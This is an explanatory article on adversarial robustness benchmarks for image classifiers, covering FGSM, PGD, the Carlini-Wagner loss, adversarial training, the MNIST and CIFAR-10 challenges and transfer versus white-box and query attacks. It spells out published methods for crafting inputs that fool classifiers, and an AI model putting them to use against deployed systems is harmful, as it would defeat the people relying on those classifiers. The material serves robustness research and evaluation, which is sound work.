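# Naturally trained and adversarially trained models as targets in adversarial robustness benchmarks

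## Adversarial examples and the two ways of training a classifier

An adversarial robustness benchmark is a standard test of how well machine-learning models keep working when someone alters their inputs to make them fail. It consists of a set of models, a set of attacks, and limits on what the attacks may do. Most benchmarks were developed for image classification, where a model assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. The usual datasets are MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

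Most models in an adversarial robustness benchmark are either naturally or adversarially trained. A naturally trained model, which researchers also call standard, vanilla or undefended, learns only from unaltered images. An adversarially trained model learns from images that the training procedure alters to increase the model's error. The two kinds respond so differently to attacks that a benchmark's results depend heavily on which kinds it includes.

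### Small changes and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. In image classification, it is usually an ordinary image x plus a small perturbation δ to its pixel values. The perturbation can be too small to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how an ImageNet network classified an image by shifting each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store.

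To say how small is small enough, a benchmark needs a measure of size. Two are common:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … ).

The perturbation budget, ε, is the size of the largest perturbation the benchmark allows, measured in its chosen norm. For CIFAR-10, a common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Some papers write the same budget as 8, on the 0–255 scale, or round it to 0.031. A perturbation can be within the budget for one norm and outside the budget for another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and shifting every one of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031 but an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, which exceeds the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for the same images.

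Norm limits are a simplification, since a real attacker has no reason to respect them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend them in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, arguing that a model that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. However, a model that withstands attacks within the limit may still fail under those conditions.

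The threat model states two limits on the attacker, the budget and the access to the target, which is the model the attack is scored against. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights and can compute gradients through it. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts images on a surrogate, a different model to which they have full access, and then applies them to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) defines this case strictly, allowing no queries to the target while the attacker crafts the images. In a query attack, the attacker also lacks the target's gradients, but sends inputs to the target and adjusts them according to its outputs, which may be full confidence scores or only the predicted label.

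Papers usually call both transfer and query attacks black-box. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), also uses a gray-box category for cases between black-box and white-box, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights. Assuming white-box access is generous to the attacker, and NIST gives the main reason for doing so, which is to test a system against the worst case.

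### FGSM, PGD and the choice of loss

White-box attacks on images use the gradient of a loss function, as training does. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model with weights θ does on image x with correct label y. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to lower the loss, while an attack holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to raise it.

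The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in a single step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel value, keeps only its sign, and moves each value by the full budget in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

If the loss is linear across the allowed region, this is the best possible ℓ∞ attack. Neural networks are nonlinear, so the best direction at x may be a poor one at the edge of that region.

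Projected gradient descent (PGD) handles the bending with many short steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to attack networks and to train them. It runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
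3. Project the result back into the allowed region. For the ℓ∞ norm this means clipping each value to within ε of the original.
4. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

In symbols, with Π for the projection:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

For example, a pixel might have a value of 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the gradient turns negative there, the next step takes it to 106. FGSM would instead take a single step from 100 to 108.

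PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point in the region. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better on those networks, but it doesn't rule out a rare point with much higher loss.

The loss itself is a further choice. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which in terms of the logits z is

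CE = −z(y) + log Σⱼ exp z(j)

Its gradient shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence in the correct class approaches 100%. Suppose a two-class model gives the right class a logit of 20 and the wrong one a logit of 5. The cross-entropy gradient then carries a factor of about 0.0000003. Taking the sign rescues a tiny gradient, but not one that the computer has rounded to zero. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss avoids the problem by comparing logits directly:

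CW = −z(y) + max z(i), over all classes i other than y

In the example it equals −15, and its gradient keeps its full size. It is also easier to interpret, because it is positive exactly when the model gets the image wrong. PGD attacks use this form. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, first wrote it for attacks that aim at one chosen wrong class, with an extra parameter κ that can require a more confident error. They compared seven objectives, and cross-entropy, the one earlier papers had most often suggested, performed worst.

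The effect of the loss depends on the model. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, PGD left 45.8% accuracy with cross-entropy and 46.8% with the CW loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined another CIFAR-10 defence on which the cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel. An improved PGD with cross-entropy lowered that model's accuracy only from 81.30% on unaltered images to 79.67%, while AutoAttack, their full set of four attacks, lowered it to 40.22%. Croce and Hein point out that the CW loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so extreme scaling could in principle defeat it too.

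### The two training objectives

Natural training looks for the weights that give the lowest expected loss on images x and labels y from the data:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, puts a maximum inside the average. It looks for the weights that give the lowest expected *worst* loss within the budget:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

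The procedure alternates between the inner maximisation, which is an attack, and the outer minimisation, which is ordinary training. For each batch of images, it runs PGD against the current weights, replaces the images with the perturbed versions, and updates the weights to lower the loss on them. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, implies that this update lowers the worst-case loss if the loss function is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

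PGD training takes much more computation than natural training. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10, so every weight update needed seven additional gradient computations. The method also needs a larger network. On MNIST, small networks that learned to classify well under natural training gave the same answer to every image under PGD training.

On CIFAR-10, with the same wide network and ε = 8, the two objectives gave these accuracies:

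| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

### Why natural training leaves a model vulnerable

A classifier small enough to work out by hand shows where the 3.5% comes from. It adds up its features and answers "+1" if the sum is positive and "−1" if it is negative. An input of class +1 has one strong feature with value 1 and 100 weak features with a mean of 0.05 each. For class −1 all the signs are reversed. Every feature has weight 1, so the typical score for class +1 is

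1 + 100 × 0.05 = 6

which is comfortably on the right side of zero. Now let an attacker change each feature by up to 0.1. The best move is to subtract 0.1 from all of them. The strong feature drops to 0.9. Each weak feature drops from 0.05 to −0.05, and together they contribute −5. The score becomes

0.9 − 5 = −4.1

and the answer is wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature goes from 1 to 0.9 and stays right.

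The perturbation does damage because it changes many features at once. Its ℓ∞ size is only 0.1, but 101 changes of 0.1 add up to 10.1. Goodfellow and colleagues made this their general explanation of adversarial examples and showed it on a real linear model. A logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate under FGSM at ε = 0.25.

Natural training uses the weak features because they improve accuracy. The example is a scaled version of one in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). Here the strong feature agrees with the label only 95% of the time. Each weak feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 and, alone, predicts the right class about 60% of the time. The sum of all 100 is right about 99.4% of the time, and the full classifier about 99.8%. The natural objective favours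 the full classifier because it is more accurate on clean inputs and the objective has no term for what an attacker could do. Under attack, the full classifier is right on about 2% of inputs, while the strong feature alone is still right on 95%. Using only the strong feature therefore gives robustness but lowers accuracy on clean inputs by nearly five points.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this trade-off applies to every classifier in their setting. If the budget is at least twice the mean of a weak feature, a classifier with a clean error rate of e can have a robust accuracy of at most 19e. A model that is right on 99% of clean inputs can therefore be right on at most 19% under attack. More training data would not help, because the conflict comes from the data distribution.

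Real image data need not behave this way, but robust models tend to have lower clean accuracy there too. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares the ten most robust models in each leaderboard track with the median naturally trained model and finds that the robust models' clean accuracy is 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points lower. The gap has narrowed over the years but has not closed. However, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when there are few training images, especially on MNIST.

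*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) also supports the idea that adversarial training makes a network discard its weak features. It reports that adversarially trained models systematically drop features that a perturbation can easily flip, and suggests that this is partly because every flipped feature adds to the loss during training.

The linear toy example accounts only for attacks that exploit predictive but fragile features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish these from attacks that exploit what they call adversarial bugs, blind spots peculiar to one trained copy of a network. To tell the two apart, they trained four more copies from different random starts and checked whether an adversarial image also changed those copies' answers. On naturally trained CIFAR-10 networks, bugs accounted for a sizeable share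 of successful attacks at very small budgets, while fragile features accounted for most at larger budgets. Adversarial training protected against both.

### Robust accuracy and why attacks overstate it

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under *every* perturbation within the budget. Robust accuracy can almost never be measured exactly, because nobody can try every perturbation. Benchmarks instead measure accuracy under a particular attack, which is always at least as high as robust accuracy.

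Accuracy measured under any attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. If a model is right on every allowed version of an image, it is right on whichever version the attack produces, so every image that counts towards robust accuracy counts towards the measured figure. The measured figure also includes any image for which a harmful perturbation exists but the attack missed it, so a weak attack gives a loose bound. If the evaluation had stopped at FGSM, it would have put the robust accuracy of the naturally trained network in the table at 32.7%. A version of the network trained only on FGSM images scored 95.1% against FGSM and 0.0% against PGD.

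Weak attacks have misled researchers many times. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used a stronger attack to reduce the accuracy under attack of PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, from 75% to below 10%. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published models with AutoAttack and got a lower figure than the original paper for all but one, by more than ten points in 13 cases. A CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, while another defence fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, so weak attacks can change how models rank as well as inflate their scores.

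Combining attacks tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy, provided the evaluator counts an image as lost when any one of them succeeds on it. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no allowed perturbation of a given image can succeed. Most models have no such proof, but where both bounds exist, they can confine the true value to a narrow range. For one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's comparison, the proven lower bound is 93.32% and the upper bound from AutoAttack is 93.96%.

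Many papers report an attack success rate instead, but Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an error counts only if the model classified the original image correctly. For the adversarially trained network in the table, PGD has a success rate of 54% if all errors count and about 48% if only errors caused by the attack do.

### Target, surrogate and baseline

A benchmark can use a model as a target, which the attack tries to fool; as a surrogate, which supplies the gradients for attacking another model; or as a baseline, a reference point for another model's result. The role does not depend on how the model was trained, so a naturally trained network can fill any of the three.

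In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the naturally trained network served as a target, a baseline and a surrogate. As a target, it kept 3.5% accuracy under PGD. Its 95.2% accuracy on clean images was the baseline for measuring how much adversarial training reduced clean accuracy. It was much less useful as a surrogate. Seven-step PGD images crafted on it left the adversarially trained network at 86.0% accuracy, barely below its clean accuracy, while the same attack run directly on that network left it at 50.0%. Reporting only the 86.0% would have made the adversarially trained network look almost immune, so the group had to state each network's role when it turned its MNIST and CIFAR-10 models into public challenges.

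## The MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges: two public networks and one secret target

In June 2017, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited anyone to attack an MNIST network that they had trained with PGD and whose weights they kept secret. In July they opened a CIFAR-10 challenge in the same format. They wanted to measure their networks' robustness more accurately, and they hoped that later work on defences would adopt the format, which makes results easier to reproduce and compare.

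Each challenge involved three networks with the same architecture:

| Network | Weights | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally trained | Public | Practice target and surrogate |
| Adversarially trained | Public | Practice target and surrogate |
| Adversarially trained, from a different random start | Secret until late 2017 | The only scored target |

Participants had full access to the weights of both public networks and could test attacks on them or use them as surrogates for the secret network. The naturally trained network was never the scored target, although the leaderboards are easy to misread. For example, the MNIST entry "PGD on the cross-entropy loss for the naturally trained public network" has an accuracy of 96.81%, which is the secret network's accuracy on images that PGD produced using the naturally trained network as a surrogate.

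If the CIFAR-10 challenge had used a naturally trained target, the first routine entry would have left nothing to improve on. When Mądry and colleagues crafted seven-step PGD images on one naturally trained CIFAR-10 network, a separately trained copy classified 0.0% of them correctly. In a similar transfer between two naturally trained copies on MNIST, the second copy classified 26.0% correctly.

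### What each rule was for

The group published the architecture and the complete training code. It withheld the weights and the random seed, the number that fixes every random choice in training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), a paper on defending against transfer attacks, gives a formal version of this threat model. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) writes training as

h ← train(H, X, Y, r)

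where H is the architecture, X and Y are the training images and labels, r is the randomness and h is the finished network. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are public datasets, so participants had everything on the right-hand side except r. They could train as many close relatives of the target as they liked. If their attacks still failed, ignorance of the defence could not be the reason.

Along with the rules, the group published a SHA-256 hash of the file containing the secret weights. SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 hexadecimal digits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The hash gave attackers no usable information about the weights, but it committed the organisers to one file. After the weights were released, anyone could recompute the hash to confirm that the organisers had not switched to a tougher network during the contest.

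A submission was a perturbed version of the whole test set, which for MNIST meant an array of 10,000 rows with 784 pixel values each. Participants emailed the file, and the organisers ran a script that checked it against the budget and measured the secret network's accuracy. Because every entry covered the same 10,000 images, nobody could improve a score by choosing easy ones. The organisers didn't need to run anyone's attack code, so participants could use any attack method.

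This format makes a transfer attack harder in one respect, because the attacker has to choose one version of each image without knowing which would fool the target. A white-box attacker can run PGD from 50 random starts and keep whichever version works.

The organisers replied to each submission with the secret network's prediction for every image, which participants could in principle have used to refine their next attempt. However, *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) reports that the submitted attacks relied on transfer and did not query the target.

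The ℓ∞ budgets, 0.3 for MNIST and the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, matched those used in training. The MNIST budget is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget, but it could not have been much larger, because a budget of 0.5 would let an attacker turn every digit into the same grey square.

Such a large budget is workable on MNIST because the images are almost black and white. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that in an average image, over 80% of pixels are exactly 0 or 1 and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 therefore undoes most of the changes an attacker can make within the budget. A naturally trained network with this rounding step had an error rate of at most 11.4% under a white-box iterative attack, about the same as the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

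The robustness is also specific to the rule. Accuracy on MNIST drops sharply when the budget rises slightly above 0.3, while on CIFAR-10 it declines smoothly. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that when the digits were rotated by 20 degrees before the attack, both the rounding network and the adversarially trained one fell to 65% accuracy, although their error rates were below 5% on digits that were only rotated. A high score in the MNIST challenge is therefore weak evidence of robustness on harder image data or to other kinds of change.

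Under the last rule, the group would eventually release the secret weights. It released the MNIST weights in October 2017 and the CIFAR-10 weights in December, closed the transfer leaderboards, and opened white-box leaderboards with the same submission format. The two leaderboards for each dataset therefore use the same network, test images, and perturbation budget, so transfer and white-box attacks can be compared directly. The MNIST challenge stopped accepting entries in May 2022.

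### The transfer leaderboards

The final MNIST transfer leaderboard has eight entries. A lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate or method | Attack | Accuracy left on the secret MNIST network |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | Trained generator | 92.76% |
| Three new adversarially trained copies | PGD | 93.54% |
| "Model B", a different architecture | FGSM, CW loss | 94.36% |
| Public naturally trained network | FGSM, CW loss | 96.08% |
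| Public naturally trained network | PGD, cross-entropy | 96.81% |
| Public adversarially trained network | Gaussian filter on selected pixels | 97.33% |
| Public adversarially trained network | FGSM, cross-entropy | 97.66% |
| Public adversarially trained network | PGD, cross-entropy | 97.79% |

These attacks had little effect. The adversarially trained MNIST network in the group's paper has a clean accuracy of 98.8%. If the secret network's clean accuracy is similar, the weakest attack reduced its accuracy by about one percentage point and the strongest by about six.

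*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the winning method, AdvGAN. It trains a neural network, the generator, to produce a perturbation for any image in a single pass. The generator is trained to keep the perturbation small while producing an image that fools a classifier and that a second network cannot distinguish from a real one. If the attacker has no access to the target's weights, the generator trains against a substitute classifier. When the generator trained directly against the published robust network, AdvGAN reduced that network's accuracy to 88.93%, nearly four points lower than in the transfer contest.

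The CIFAR-10 transfer leaderboard is shorter:

| Surrogate | Attack | Accuracy left on the secret CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Public adversarially trained network | PGD, cross-entropy | 63.39% |
| Public adversarially trained network | PGD, CW loss | 64.38% |
| Public adversarially trained network | FGSM, CW loss | 67.25% |
| Public naturally trained network | FGSM, CW loss | 85.23% |

The organisers supplied all four entries when they opened the contest, and no outside participant beat their best one in the next five months. The 63.39% figure therefore comes from a standard attack on an obvious surrogate, and a more determined effort might have lowered it.

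The better public surrogate differed between the two datasets. On MNIST, it was the naturally trained network. PGD with cross-entropy reduced the secret target's accuracy to 96.81% with examples crafted on that network and to 97.79% with examples crafted on the adversarially trained one, a difference of 98 images out of 10,000. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was much better. FGSM with the CW loss reduced the target's accuracy to 67.25% with examples from that network and to 85.23% with examples from the naturally trained one, a difference of 1,798 images.

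The CIFAR-10 result holds with seven-step PGD as well as FGSM. With PGD, replacing the naturally trained surrogate with an adversarially trained copy lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network from 86.0% to 64.2%. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) used other surrogates on CIFAR-10 and also found the adversarially trained ones more effective, but did not repeat the comparison on MNIST.

The MNIST result is much less certain. It rests on one network of each kind, and other adversarially trained surrogates produced stronger attacks than the public one. In the group's paper, PGD images from an independently trained copy reduced an adversarially trained MNIST network's accuracy to 96.0%, below the 96.81% from the natural surrogate in the challenge. Florian Tramèr's attack, which used three adversarially trained copies, reduced accuracy to 93.54%. The leaderboard therefore supports only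 the claim that this particular adversarially trained network was a poor surrogate for these attacks, not that natural surrogates are generally better on MNIST.

The surrogate's architecture also mattered. Model B comes from *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, which uses the plain letter for a network without adversarial training. It has three convolutional layers, one more than the secret network, and randomly drops a fifth of the input pixels during training. The same attack reduced the secret network's accuracy to 94.36% when run on Model B, compared with 96.08% when run on the public naturally trained network. Mądry and colleagues had expected surrogates with the target's own architecture to produce the strongest attacks. The MNIST entries suggest the opposite, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* also found that attacks on adversarially trained models were stronger when the surrogate had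 a different architecture.

### Possible reasons for the reversal

No experiment in the challenges tested why the order changed, so any explanation is conjecture. One possible explanation is gradient masking on MNIST, which means that a network's gradients give an attacker little help in finding adversarial images, even though such images exist close to the original.

Mądry and colleagues looked inside the public and secret MNIST networks, which differ only in their random starting weights. In both, adversarial training had reduced the first layer to a few threshold filters. Only 3 of its 32 filters did anything, and each computed

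max(0, αx − β)

for a single pixel value x, with constants α and β. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5. A pixel with value 0.3 gives an output of 0, and so does a pixel with value 0.31, so the gradient through the filter is zero. But the budget allows the attacker to raise the pixel to 0.6, which switches the filter on. An attack that uses this network's gradient at the original image gets no sign that the change would help. A naturally trained network has no such thresholds, so its gradient may push the pixel upwards and across the secret network's threshold.

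The white-box leaderboard offers some support for this idea. FGSM with the CW loss, computed on the secret MNIST network, left 96.40% accuracy. The same attack did more damage when computed on the naturally trained network (96.08%) or model B (94.36%). The target's own gradient at the original image was therefore less useful for attacking it than the gradients of these other networks. On CIFAR-10, the target's own gradient was by far the most useful. FGSM left 54.92% accuracy when computed on the target, compared with 67.25% when computed on the adversarially trained surrogate.

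However, thresholds explain the FGSM results better than the PGD results, because PGD's random start already moves some pixels across the threshold and its later steps recompute the gradient.

A second possibility is that the perturbations PGD found were specific to the public MNIST network. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) compared gradients at 100 random points around each of several test images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks behaved almost linearly within the budget, whereas the MNIST network from the challenge was neither linear nor smooth. An uneven loss surface has many separate peaks, and a copy with different starting weights may have its peaks elsewhere. That would fit the success of the attack on three copies at once, because a perturbation that raises the loss of all three is less likely to depend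 on the details of any one.

The surrogate's own robustness may also weaken the attack. A single run of 100-step PGD fools the secret MNIST network on only 7.5% of images. If the public copy is equally robust, the attacker submits perturbations that failed even on the surrogate for more than 90% of images. Perturbations computed on a naturally trained surrogate fool at least that surrogate on nearly every image. This handicap is smaller on CIFAR-10, where PGD fools the adversarially trained network on more than half of the images.

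But the handicap cannot explain why the naturally trained surrogate fails on CIFAR-10, where almost all perturbations fool the surrogate but hardly any fool the target. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* suggests that the two kinds of network respond to different features of an image, so that a change that misleads one has no effect on the other. Restricting the comparison to images that fooled the surrogate would help separate these explanations.

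### White-box attacks on the released weights

With the weights public, the organisers first ran their standard attacks. On MNIST, one run of 100-step PGD with cross-entropy loss reduced the network's accuracy to 92.52%, and 50 random restarts reduced it to 89.62%. On CIFAR-10, one run of 20-step PGD reduced accuracy to 47.04%.

Later entries improved on these figures slowly. The MNIST record fell to 88.79% in August 2018 and to 88.00% in August 2021 with Guided Local Attack, 1.62 points below the first restarted PGD result from almost four years earlier. On CIFAR-10, PGD with ten restarts reached 45.21% in August 2018, and the Distributionally Adversarial Attack led the leaderboard that month with 44.71%. Gowal and colleagues then lowered the figure to 44.03%, and Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) lowered it to 44.00% in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*.

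Gowal and colleagues' method, MultiTargeted, changes which wrong class PGD targets. Ordinary PGD with the CW loss raises whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit. Suppose an image can move in only two directions. Moving right brings class 1's logit closer to the correct class's but never above it, while moving left gives class 2 the highest logit. A run that starts on the right will keep raising class 1's logit up to the edge of the perturbation budget and fail. If half of random starts are on the right, one run succeeds 50% of the time, and at least one of two runs succeeds 75% of the time. MultiTargeted makes a separate run for each wrong class, so the run targeting class 2 succeeds every time. Gowal and colleagues proved that the method always finds the best attack if the network is linear within the budget.

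The results on the two secret, adversarially trained networks fit this theory. On the nearly linear CIFAR-10 network, MultiTargeted beat ordinary PGD with the same number of gradient computations, reducing accuracy to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for PGD. On the uneven MNIST network, ordinary PGD with 1,800 restarts did slightly better, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted.

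Tashiro and colleagues improved the starting points instead. A network may give nearly the same logits for random starts whose pixels differ. Their method picks a random direction in the space of logits, takes two gradient steps that move the output in that direction, and then begins PGD. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the resulting starting points were about 15 times as far apart in their logits as random ones. With these starts, the attack lowered accuracy to 44.00% using 3,000 gradient steps per image, whereas by their count MultiTargeted needed 180,000 to reach 44.03%.

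On CIFAR-10, these very different methods ended within a few hundredths of a point of each other, which suggests that gradient attacks can't lower the accuracy much further. This isn't proof, because the figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

### How far transfer attacks overstated robustness

The two kinds of leaderboard give very different pictures of the same networks:

| Accuracy left on the secret network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
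|---|---|---|
| Best entry crafted on the public naturally trained network | 96.08% | 85.23% |
| Best transfer entry | 92.76% | 63.39% |
| Best initial white-box entry | 89.62% | 47.04% |
| Lowest white-box result | 88.00% | 44.00% |

A benchmark with only the transfer leaderboard would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 4.8 points on MNIST and 19.4 points on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 gap is 18.7 points when measured against the 44.71% accuracy that led the white-box leaderboard in August 2018. If the naturally trained network had been the only surrogate, the overstatement would have been 8.1 points on MNIST and 41.2 points on CIFAR-10, and the CIFAR-10 network would have seemed almost unaffected by attack.

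The gap between transfer and white-box attacks looks small on MNIST mainly because the network makes few errors under any attack. The network misclassified 724 of the 10,000 images under the best transfer attack and 1,200 under the best white-box attack. On CIFAR-10 the numbers were 3,661 and 5,600. The best transfer attack therefore produced 40% fewer errors than the best white-box attack on MNIST and 35% fewer on CIFAR-10. These counts include images that the networks misclassify without any attack.

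White-box attackers had years to work on the networks, while transfer attackers had a few months, so some of the gap could reflect extra effort rather than white-box access. This can explain only a small part of the gap, because the organisers' initial white-box entries, all standard PGD or FGSM, had already brought accuracy 3.1 points below the best transfer result on MNIST and 16.4 points below it on CIFAR-10.

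Nor did attackers need the weights to close most of the CIFAR-10 gap. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly treated the released networks as black boxes and attacked them with SignHunter, a query attack that uses no surrogate. It tries to find the sign of the gradient for every pixel without computing the gradient:

1. Start with a guess that assigns a plus or minus to every pixel value.
2. Flip all the signs, ask the target for its loss on the resulting image, and keep the flip if the loss is at least as high as before.
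3. Do the same for each half of the pixels, then each quarter, and so on down to single values.
4. Stop as soon as the target makes an error, or start again from the new image if queries remain.

With at most 5,000 queries per image, SignHunter reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 47.16%, about the same as a single run of white-box PGD. Its successful attacks took 569 queries on average. Most of the 19.4-point overstatement therefore came from relying on the available surrogates, and very little from the lack of gradients.

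On MNIST, SignHunter reduced the network's accuracy to 91.47%, only 1.3 points below the best transfer attack. Square Attack, which also uses only the target's outputs and no gradients, reduced the same network's accuracy to 88.25% in January 2020, within a quarter of a point of the best result any attack has achieved on it.

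## What a naturally trained target shows about an attack

Researchers who propose an attack usually test it mainly on naturally trained networks. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of transfer and query attacks, is typical. For transfer attacks, 14 of its 17 ImageNet targets and 8 of its 9 CIFAR-10 targets are naturally trained. For query attacks, the counts are 5 of 8 and 4 of 6, respectively. Testing on a naturally trained network quickly shows whether an attack works at all, but is much less useful for deciding which of two working attacks is stronger, unless the benchmark measures more than the success rate at one budget.

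### What the target is good for

The simplest use of a naturally trained target is to check that an attack's code works. Carlini and colleagues warn that it is easy to design an attack that would fail against every model, so they advise authors to try a new attack on a model they know to be insecure. A naturally trained network is the obvious choice. PGD reduces such a network's accuracy to a few per cent, so if a new white-box attack with the same budget reduces it only to 60%, the attack is probably faulty.

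High clean accuracy makes this check easier to interpret. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on a shared set of models. One was the TorchAttacks library's version of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. In the ℓ2 tests on CIFAR-10, this code made one prediction per image, computed no gradients and stopped. Its success rate on a naturally trained network was 5.2%, presumably the images that the network gets wrong without any attack. On a network with a certified defence, which is training designed to make robustness provable, the same code had a success rate of 61%, because that network misclassifies many unaltered images. Someone who saw only the 61% could have mistaken this for a moderately successful attack.

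A naturally trained target also allows comparison with earlier papers, since most of them report results on one. If a new paper uses the same published weights as an earlier one, the target can't cause their results to differ. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists two other causes of disagreement: library developers rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code, and researchers give their attacks different amounts of computation.

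Finally, a naturally trained target shows how well an attack works without a defence. *RobustBlack* (2024), for instance, tests 13 black-box attacks on a naturally trained ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, so the drop in success between the two measures the effect of the defence. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar test for new defences, in which the evaluator removes the parts meant to provide security and attacks the remaining model. If that model still seems robust, some other component, such as a layer without useful gradients, is probably making the attack fail.

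### Why success rates stop separating attacks

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, compared three attacks under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … . Besides APGD, they used FMN, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works, and SLIDE, which concentrates each step on the pixel values with the largest gradients. The budget was 4 for the small CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Success rates on the naturally trained targets, counting only images that the target had classified correctly, were:

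| Target | APGD | FMN | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 96.04% | 95.98% | 90.80% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 96.91% | 96.40% | 89.31% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 97.48% | 96.15% | 93.34% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 97.38% | 92.22% | 91.40% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 89.03% | 89.69% | 86.29% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 63.50% | 76.00% | 71.12% |

On the first target, APGD leads FMN by 0.06 percentage points, or six images in every 10,000. Both attacks score so close to the maximum that there is little room for a difference between them, though the weaker SLIDE is still distinguishable.

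The last row shows that the ceiling depends on the budget as well as the training. ViT-B/16, a transformer, is also naturally trained, but a budget of 20 is small enough that FMN leads APGD by 12.5 points. APGD's 63.50% was also well below what the budget allowed. When Shirian and colleagues added a second limit of 4/255 on the change to any pixel value, APGD's success rate rose to 67.25%. An extra limit cannot create new adversarial images, so the search without it must have missed some. A naturally trained target can therefore expose a weak search if the budget is small enough, but it rarely does at the usual budgets.

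An invented example shows how little information is left near the ceiling. Attacks A and B each run on the same 1,000 images against a naturally trained network, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A succeeds on 996 images and B on 993. The standard error of a success rate p measured on n images is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

which gives 0.20 points for A and 0.26 for B. If the two results were independent, their difference of 0.3 points would have a standard error of 0.33 points, larger than the difference itself.

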